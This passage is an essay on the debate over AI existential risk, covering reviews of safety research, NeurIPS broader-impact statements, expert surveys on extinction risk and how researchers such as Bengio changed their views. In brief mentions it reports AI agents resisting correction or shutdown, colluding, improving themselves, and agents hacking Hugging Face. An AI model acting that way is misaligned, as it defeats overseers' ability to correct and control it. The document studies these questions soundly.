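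Many AI ethics researchers would object to extinction warnings even if they came from a completely open community. They argue that attention is limited, so a politician who worries about superintelligence has less time for facial recognition or biased hiring software. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Another step is that extinction warnings gave technology executives too much influence. The paper concedes that executives who oppose regulation and offer to police themselves could distract from present harms, but questions whether the warnings made them prominent. It also notes that companies show strong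 concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in 2025, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and asked what worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

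These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't displace a person's concern about the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this but notes that they don't settle institutional questions, such as who gets funding, whose expertise counts and what regulators work on. A minister worried about both problems may still have time for only one AI bill. This constraint is especially relevant to recruiting, because a doctoral student who cares equally about discrimination and extinction can write only one thesis. The participants were also members of the public responding to headlines, so the results provide little evidence about how researchers choose their projects. Testing whether extinction warnings displace other concerns within institutions would require data on grants, hiring and legislative time.

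*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI could make other existential risks worse by damaging societies and their politics. For instance, recommendation systems that spread false medical claims could make it harder to contain an engineered pandemic. This connection doesn't settle how to divide a budget between present harms and existential risks, because some present harms deserve attention even though they have little connection to human survival.

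### Safety work without extinction

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed published safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which Kasirzadeh later summarised for Tech Policy Press. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI or ML with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, produced 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the citations. After removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, they had 383.

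They sorted these papers into eight types of risk:

| Type of risk, from most to least common | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reached its answer |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
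| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries a dangerous action while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an input to fool the model |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent modifies itself or resists correction |

Very few papers directly discussed existential risk, and these all fell in the least common category and made up only part of it. Roughly two-thirds of the 383 papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, according to Tech Policy Press. Kasirzadeh therefore sees AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer, and fears that a narrow focus on extinction puts off researchers who do this work for other reasons. She still considers existential risk a legitimate subject.

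Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found few papers on extinction largely because of where they looked. As they acknowledge, their review left out the safety community's forums and covered preprints only patchily. It also counted some ordinary machine-learning work, such as a method for classifying uncertain data. The 11 papers from which they followed citations included *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead author was Dario Amodei. Some of the practical research they found therefore grew out of work by people who take catastrophe very seriously. The review can't show that the field would have produced the same research if no one had worried about extinction.

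Kasirzadeh expects critics to say that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence. She answers that early aircraft inspections grew into strict airworthiness rules over decades, as engineers learned from failures. The comparison works only if AI fails in small ways first, and Aaronson and Kokotajlo disagreed over much the same question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini dislike both framings. They think "AI safety" should cover all work against harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and that people should judge each project on its merits.

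A larger follow-up, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), addressed some of the gaps. It compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, this time including work from Anthropic, OpenAI, MIRI and other organisations. Almost all the work on people's inability to challenge automated decisions and on the use of algorithms to manage workers came from ethics researchers, while almost all the work on AI systems that collude or improve themselves came from safety researchers. Both groups wrote about unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can explain, though often with different aims. For example, an ethics researcher might ask whether someone refused a loan can get an explanation she can act on, whereas a safety researcher might want to look inside the model to monitor and control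 it.

The safety and ethics literatures have also grown more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to compare the meanings of titles and abstracts, and found that safety papers had moved towards ethics papers more than the reverse. They warn that AI writing tools may recently have made all papers sound more similar. One of them sorted all the papers into categories, using only titles and abstracts. Even so, the overlap makes it harder to argue that recruiting for one side must take researchers away from the other.

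### Broader-impact statements

People concerned about the present effects of computing have also changed how ML researchers publish. In 2018 a group led by the computer scientist Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as its benefits. Two years later the programme chairs of NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader-impact statement describing the work's possible good and bad consequences.

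The NeurIPS rule covered far more research than a university ethics board does. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that such boards review studies of human subjects or their data, whereas the rule applied to every paper. Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that a discussion was not applicable. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as thin and mentions two unofficial guides. Hecht wrote one. A group made up largely of researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the other, and it included Jan Leike, who later recruited Aaronson to OpenAI. The safety community therefore deserves some credit for a reform that critics of extinction warnings might like to claim.

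Formal compliance with the compulsory section was high. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses 1,898 statements, which equals the number of papers NeurIPS accepted that year. Little about effort can be inferred from this count, because authors could satisfy the rule by writing "not applicable". An earlier study of 35 preprints had identified limitations in how authors anticipated harm. Another group read 300 of the final statements and found that they differed in how specific and certain they were. Authors discussed privacy, jobs and the environment, but also efficiency and robustness, which ML papers usually present as technical strengths. Some authors may have just restated their results as benefits to society.

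Abuhamad (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers to help improve the new rule requiring broader impact statements. The paper argued that there were enough researchers to be worth mobilising, even though others share responsibility for ethics. A serious weakness of the rule was that researchers wrote the statement when they submitted a paper, after they had chosen the question, trained the models and found the results. Reviewers also had few agreed standards for judging the statements, and *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* suggests involving specialists from other disciplines.

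In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. ICML later introduced its own impact statement, with instructions that included a ready-made sentence for authors who thought no consequences of their work needed highlighting.

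## Have machine-learning researchers become more concerned?

Surveys are better evidence of researchers' opinions than compulsory paragraphs about harm, which show little about what their writers believe. The surveys suggest that mainstream ML researchers became more concerned about advanced AI between 2016 and 2024, though by less than the headline figures imply. Support for safety research rose a great deal, mostly before ChatGPT came out. The typical estimate of the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, stayed at 5% until 2023 and then rose to 10%. Much of that rise is probably because people tend to answer in round numbers.

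Most of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has kept the questions almost identical so that she can compare results across years. Some critics distrust the results because the group has ties to the AI safety community.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

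The record starts slightly earlier, with a survey from 2012 and 2013 reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). It received answers from 170 people, about 31% of those invited. Some had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or another on artificial general intelligence, some belonged to the Greek AI association, and the rest were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

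On average, these respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18%, but people from the conference on general intelligence gave 24% and the most cited authors gave 8%. Later surveys of ordinary ML authors gave lower figures mainly because different people answered, so the drop is not good evidence that researchers had become less concerned.

For the first ESPAI wave, in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 352 of them, about 21%, replied. The survey's definition of HLMI was much more demanding, since it required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. Respondents also assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent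 put 5% on the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two conferences and resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Respondents overall gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, on a slightly looser definition. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%, on a similar but not identical question. In a companion paper, 68% of 524 researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

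Two more surveys took place in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. In one, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century that is at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large share, but "plausibly" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Nobody had asked the field this question before, so the result can't show whether concern was rising.

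AI Impacts ran its second wave that summer, and 738 people replied, about 17% of those it contacted. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. AI Impacts also added more direct questions about extinction. One group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second median should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. AI Impacts had assigned people to the questions at random, so a change of wording can apparently double the median.

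In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, up from two in its previous survey. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. The median estimates of extinction risk did not change, but the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12 years earlier.

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median on the general extinction question was now 10%. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is "uncertain,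 unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This fits the HLMI forecasts well, but "unsafe" is a little strong, since about half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome below 10%.

| ESPAI wave | Respondents (response rate) | Median chance of extinction or similar | Want safety research prioritised more | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 49% | 2061 |
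| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

The 5% for 2016 comes from the question about extremely bad outcomes, because AI Impacts had not yet written the other questions. The 10% for 2024 comes from the general extinction question. In 2022 and 2023 the median answer to both questions was 5%, so the change of question is less of a problem for comparing the two figures.

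### Three measures that moved at different times

The three measures in the table changed at different times, which suggests that researchers did not simply grow more worried as AI improved. Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022 and then hardly changed. The date for HLMI moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. The median for extinction didn't move until 2024. On the Future of Life Institute podcast *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*, Grace said that forecasts of progress had shifted a lot while answers about extinction had barely changed.

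The rise in support for safety research is the largest change in opinion, and Zhang and colleagues' 68% suggests that most of the rise had happened by 2019. But people can want more safety research without being afraid of extinction. AI Impacts defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than increasing its abilities, and its examples included making models easier to interpret and studying policy. A researcher who worries about biased hiring software could reasonably support more of it. Zhang and colleagues used their own definition of safety, so their 68% is not strictly comparable with the earlier and later figures. The meaning of "AI safety" also widened outside the surveys, so a researcher in 2024 may have had a different kind of work in mind from one in 2016.

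The wording could also hide a later increase. AI Impacts asked whether safety research should have a higher priority than it has now, so the baseline changed with each survey. Silva's count showed that safety papers were becoming much more common. If researchers had wanted the same amount of safety work throughout, more of them should have been satisfied by 2024. Instead, the share asking for more rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, so they may have wanted considerably more than before. Ticking that box also takes little effort, and a researcher who does so may not intend to change her own work.

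The HLMI forecasts measure when researchers expect very capable machines, and a researcher can expect them by 2042 and welcome the prospect. In the 2023 wave, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, although AI Impacts found that nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Shorter timelines leave less time to solve any safety problems, which is a reason for more concern, but many researchers evidently didn't draw that conclusion in 2023.

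Even the forecasts depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. The 2024 answers gave an even chance by 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. Definitions and wording may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts doesn't know why it is so large. Both dates have been getting earlier (the date for full automation was 2164 in the 2022 wave and 2116 in 2023), so the direction of change is more believable than any of the dates.

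### How a median can double

When asked for a probability, most people answer 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and almost nobody answers 7%. This clustering, which statisticians call heaping, makes a median stay the same for years and then jump.

Suppose that 101 researchers answer in 2023, with 52 saying 5% or less and 49 saying 10% or more. The median is the 51st answer, counting from the lowest, and it is 5%. The next year, two people who had said 5% say 10% instead, and everyone else repeats their answer. Now 50 people say 5% or less and 51 say 10% or more, so the median is 10%. It has doubled because two people changed their minds slightly, while the average has risen by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

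The average is therefore a useful check on what happened in 2024. On the general extinction question, it rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%. That increase of about an eighth is larger than the one in the example, but far less than a doubling. However, a few very high answers can pull an average up, and there were many high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares chatbots' estimates with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023, shows that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70%. With opinions that far apart, two samples could differ somewhat by chance.

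Another way to compare the waves is by the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% did so in 2024, across three pooled versions of the extinction question. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives a range of 37.8% to 51.4% across four questions. The apparent rise is therefore anywhere from zero to 13 points, depending on which 2023 figure is used.

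The published figures allow a rough comparison. In 2023, about half of those who answered an extinction question saw the general version, about a quarter saw the version about losing control, and the rest saw one about the next 100 years. Only the version about control had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must belong to it. The other two had medians of 5%, so fewer than half of the people who saw them gave 10% or more, but neither share can have been below 37.8%, the lowest of the four. Weighting the three versions by how many people saw them puts the 2023 share giving at least 10% between 41% and 50%. If AI Impacts used similar proportions in 2024, that share rose by between 1 and 10 percentage points.

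Researchers' answers about other dangers show no general rise in alarm. In 2023, 86% thought that AI's potential to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. In 2024, the figures were 83% and 77%. Support for much slower AI progress rose from 5% to 9%, but when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

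### Who answers the survey

Most people invited to take the survey never answer, and the share who do has fallen with every wave. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the survey will overstate how worried the field is. In a forum thread titled *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic of the 2023 wave calculated that AI Impacts had paid respondents about $138,000. The critic suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and offering each $100, which might cost less and persuade a larger share to reply. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked how large the critic thought the bias could be.

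The answer depends on how much more likely worried people are to reply. If 25% of all researchers would give extinction a chance of at least 10%, and they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 40% of the respondents. If they were three times as likely to reply, a true share of about 18% would produce the same 40%. One participant in the thread thought an effect of that size was implausible, because the invitation had described a survey about progress in AI and gave worried people no special reason to take part.

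Grace makes several arguments of this kind in her reply to critics. AI Impacts writes individually to every author it can find, pays $50 and sends reminders, and the invitation does not mention risk. In 2023, about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably gone before extinction first came up, on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

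She also points out that low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it suggests a rate of only about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. Some of the bias that AI Impacts could measure would have lowered the survey's estimates of risk. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to reply than average, and those who did reply gave higher estimates of the risk. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

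Her best evidence comes from researchers who had barely thought about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the number of safety researchers in the sample. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%. People who had hardly thought about superhuman AI probably didn't fill in a 15-minute survey out of fear of it. Field, who surveyed AI experts in 2025, studied more directly how familiarity with safety ideas relates to concern.

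Grace calculates that even if the least concerned people had dropped out or skipped questions in 2023, the corrected median would still have been 5%. That is a good defence of the 2023 figure but a weaker one of the 10% median in 2024, because the same correction could easily undo the increase. Of every 100 people who answered an extinction question in 2024, 51 gave at least 10%. If five unconcerned people were missing for every 100 who answered, including them would lower that share to 51 out of 105, or slightly under 49%, and the median would drop below 10%.

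The measured trend also depends on whether the bias stayed the same. If 42% of all researchers would give at least 10% in both years, and everyone is equally likely to reply in 2023, that year's survey will show 42%. If worried researchers are then 1.4 times as likely as the rest to reply in 2024, the survey will show 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. We have no particular reason to think this happened. But the response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so even if the 2023 respondents were typical, we can't assume the 2024 respondents were equally typical.

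Some people decline the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he had looked through the 2023 questions and decided not to take part. He objected that many of them were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they declined. Only 12 answered, out of tens of thousands of invitations, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what such research might lead to.

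The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of the researchers who build the most powerful systems. AI Impacts finds respondents through their conference papers, and the leading AI companies now publish much less at those conferences. Their staff might be more worried than university researchers because they see new models first, or less worried because they have chosen to build them. We can't tell which from the survey, and anyone planning to recruit or persuade people at those companies needs to know.

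Each wave also includes a largely new set of people. The number of authors at the main conferences has grown quickly, and many who published in 2023 were still at school in 2016. Concern in the field can therefore rise because newcomers hold different opinions, even if no individual becomes more worried. That would be much less encouraging for someone planning to persuade established researchers than evidence that people like them had changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues did recontact people from the 2016 wave, and found that the forecasts of researchers first approached in 2019 were similar to those from 2016. They made that comparison before ChatGPT, and the later waves don't repeat it.

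### What researchers mean by 5% or 10%

The survey question covers both human extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. Aaron Scher of MIRI described a narrower outcome when he told a broadcaster that the median researcher gave roughly a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other problems.

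Researchers also mention different dangers when they can choose their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of researchers wrote down what worried them and the research team sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Grace thinks the survey's method was weaker than hers, because only 4% of those invited replied and the organisers didn't fully explain how they chose whom to invite. Still, the result is easy to reconcile with ESPAI's, since someone may put the chance of extinction at 5% if asked but worry more about problems such as unreliable medical software.

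In the 2024 ESPAI wave, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for false information. A safety organisation recruiting researchers may hear about the 10% figure and overestimate how many already share its priorities.

The percentages may be unreliable. In one experiment, people first read the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave an ordinary percentage. Grace replies that this is a single study. She also argues that someone who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, so the many people who answered 5 or 10 must believe the risk is higher than that. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether a researcher who types 5 has a stable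 belief or is just picking a small number that sounds respectable. Grace also says that the forecasts vary with the wording of the question and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

In 2023, between a third and a half of ESPAI respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome about as bad as extinction. Even if these figures are rough, they make it very hard to apply Oren Etzioni's claim that only a fringe worried about superintelligence to these respondents. ESPAI's results are much better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how quickly that number is growing.

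### Specialist panels and a poll from October 2026

Panels of AI risk specialists usually produce more alarming results, but they can't measure opinion in the wider field, because people generally join them after deciding that the subject is important. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, in which they read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. The listed contributors include people from an AI security programme at Berkeley and many who work independently. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe could mean more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Such a panel can be very useful for comparing risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but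 if its members became more worried next year, that would show nothing about a typical author at NeurIPS.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending a Harvard event about the danger a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the speakers began, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Small newspaper polls have a similar problem. A Swedish newspaper sent one to 50 Nordic researchers and experts, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The most pessimistic estimates, of 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, and some of the others refused to give an estimate.

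The most recent poll of AI researchers is by Cybernews, an online publication about technology and security. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, it questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

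That result doesn't show that opinion has moved sharply since ESPAI's 2024 wave, in which 34% preferred a slower pace. The two groups answered different questions, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The Cybernews respondents also held some unusual views for AI researchers. More than a fifth thought artificial general intelligence already existed, and about a quarter thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI to have a good effect in the long run.

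The timing makes the poll harder to interpret. It took place a few months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and after several weeks when, by Portfolio's somewhat exaggerated account, industry experts warned about AI almost every day. People may well have been more worried in October 2026 than in December 2024. ESPAI's latest answers predate the hack, so checking this would require asking a similar sample the same questions again.

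## What changed researchers' minds: advocates or the systems themselves?

Surveys seldom cover how researchers formed their views, so the evidence for why opinion changed comes from researchers' own accounts, the signatures on open letters, and the order of events. This evidence suggests that the safety community supplied the ideas, often years in advance, and that new AI systems later led some prominent researchers to take them seriously. The evidence about ordinary researchers is much weaker. Their median estimate of extinction risk stayed the same during the year when the most famous converts changed their minds.

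The first of three main explanations is that advocates changed researchers' minds as their arguments about extinction gradually spread through the field. If this is right, researchers should have grown more worried after the major books and open letters, regardless of what AI could do at the time, and those who had heard the arguments most should have changed their views the most.

Another explanation is that companies found that alignment methods improved their products, so researchers took up alignment as they would any other profitable technique. If so, we would expect far more people to have started working on alignment once language models became products, but few of them to have come to fear human extinction.

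The last explanation is that researchers who had dismissed the arguments were frightened when they saw a system do something they had expected to be decades away. If so, they should have changed their minds within months of that system's release, and they should mention it when they explain why.

These explanations may each account for a different change. Working on alignment, fearing extinction and saying so in public are separate steps, and many researchers have taken only one of them.

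### Arguments without systems, 2013 to 2016

The years before GPT-3 are the best test of what advocates could do alone, because no AI system was yet capable enough to frighten many people. Stuart Russell spoke about the danger of AI on a panel at IJCAI, a leading AI conference, in 2013. In April 2014 he published an article about the danger with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark, a few months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. That October, Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon".

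In a series of posts in 2026, David Krueger recalled that when he was a master's student in Montreal, the press coverage annoyed almost every AI researcher, and that they considered it ignorant. He still thinks the book helped, because researchers who would happily have ignored the subject had to defend themselves in public.

Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell, despite his textbook, as a representative of an older kind of AI that deep learning was replacing. Journalists wanted to hear from deep learning's leaders, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and all three played down the danger. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people who worried about it had read too much science fiction. He sent his research group a radio interview in which he said so and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter, from 2015. Krueger objected, and the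 discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio.

A document on research priorities accompanied the 2015 letter. Krueger told the group that the document lacked urgency, probably because it was written to win wide support. But he also quoted its explanation that a machine might resist being switched off because it couldn't then complete its task. Bengio had therefore received one of the safety community's central arguments by email about eight years before he changed his mind.

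Open hostility faded fairly soon. Bengio came to think that a few people should probably study the problem, although other problems were more pressing. Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, the same year as the first safety workshop at a top machine-learning conference, and Krueger found that people had become polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would call that cool and start describing their own work on computer vision. He felt that people were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they didn't want to hear about.

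Advocates can claim some success from this period. Most of the rise in support for safety research had apparently happened by late 2019, before GPT-3 came out and before alignment had much commercial value, so neither fear nor usefulness explains it well. Other events may have contributed, such as the publicity about biased software, and people inside machine learning, including those who wrote *Concrete Problems*, deserve some of the credit. But Krueger's polite strangers suggest that making safety respectable did not make researchers much more afraid.

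### When alignment became useful

Krueger was surprised that so few AI researchers took up alignment out of curiosity, since scientists usually enjoy new and fundamental problems. He says large language models eventually attracted them. GPT-3 could do many things in 2020, but getting it to do them took specialised skill. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Training on human preferences greatly reduced this problem, and companies could charge for the resulting models.

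Krueger says interest in alignment surged from 2020. For a while, students wanted to work on it but their professors told them it was a waste of time, much as he had seen happen with deep learning. Most of the field had dismissed the problem, but within a few years, he writes, everyone accepted it as a central technical challenge. The usual attitude was that alignment was obviously a problem but didn't threaten human existence.

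Krueger gives most of the credit for this change to commercial value. His claim is easier to believe because he has campaigned on extinction for more than a decade and now runs Evitable, so he has a reason to credit campaigners instead. The growth in safety papers after 2020 also fits his account. But donors were paying for more safety research in those years, and training programmes were expanding, so we can't tell from the number of papers which cause mattered most.

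He may also remember the change as faster and more complete than it was. Hendrycks and Woodside were still complaining of eye-rolling in 2022.

The usefulness explanation gives advocates a larger role than it seems to, because the profitable technique came from alignment researchers. Companies would presumably have found some other way to make their models follow instructions, because customers wanted it, but they might not have called the work alignment or had any reason to look up the people already doing it. According to Krueger, the new interest in alignment brought some curiosity about older alignment research and why the people who did it were so worried about extinction. Most newcomers did not engage seriously with that worry, but they had at least heard of it by the time ChatGPT came out.

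### Did opinion turn before ChatGPT?

Krueger says real fear began in 2021 and 2022, when professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had started telling him that they were seriously worried about human extinction and asking what to do. People had earlier asked him what alignment was and how it worked, but now some said he had been right. He does not claim that everyone had been persuaded, but he thought the sceptics had become discouraged.

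If he is right about the date, ChatGPT can't have started the change. GPT-3 and its successors may have frightened specialists who followed language models closely well before the public had seen a chatbot. Other evidence from the time supports only a modest version of this account. In *Facing ai extinction*, a magazine column from April 2023, Krueger was still asking why so many AI researchers dismissed the risk and why more experts weren't speaking up. ESPAI's survey in the summer of 2022 also found the same median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome as in 2016.

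Krueger's memories and his column could both be accurate. Worried professors had a good reason to seek out the colleague best known for worrying, so Krueger would have met far more of them than of unworried ones. He also remembers colleagues hinting about extinction to see how others would react, which suggests that some kept their concerns private. His dates need some caution, though, because he told the Canadian MPs that ChatGPT came out in 2023, when OpenAI had released it in November 2022. The error is small, but a few months matter a good deal here. Most likely, a minority of researchers became frightened before ChatGPT, and Krueger was well placed to meet them.

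### Bengio, Hinton and the winter after ChatGPT

Many researchers had dismissed the danger because AI systems were so bad at most things. Nicholas Carlini, who later helped write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, represented Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2. He went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, he now says he was right about GPT-2 but for the wrong reasons, because it harmed nobody only by being too incompetent to do so. He thinks the people who warned about what later tools might do were right.

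Bengio has given a much fuller account of how he changed his mind. He objected to a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said. He explains what he did mean in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI and understood the arguments "intellectually", but he still believed that AI research was good for society and felt good about his part in it.

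At the time he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. A machine built that far in the future would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so it was hard to see how anyone could design safety measures for it. The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it difficult to feel threatened.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found incoherent answers. His research was on deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2", and the mistakes seemed to confirm that AI was still a long way from it. Within a month or two, however, he was more and more impressed. The chatbot had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed no basic design principle and had only used more computing power,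 longer training and more or better data.

Bengio had argued in papers that system 2 reasoning needed ingredients that current models lacked, and had spent more than two years on a method that might supply them. If larger models were already gaining some of this ability, and methods like his could supply the rest, human-level AI might be close. He changed his estimate from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

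Bengio's explanation at the time was consistent with this later account. Matuschak's notes, *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, quote him on 5 April 2023 as blaming an "unexpected acceleration" and saying he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier.

Bengio's case is strong evidence for the view that researchers changed their minds because the systems themselves frightened them. One of his students had argued with him at length, and he had evaluated a book on the subject, yet he changed his mind only after he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. But he had learned what to fear from the arguments he had rejected. A researcher who had never encountered them might have seen GPT-4 only as the success of their life's work.

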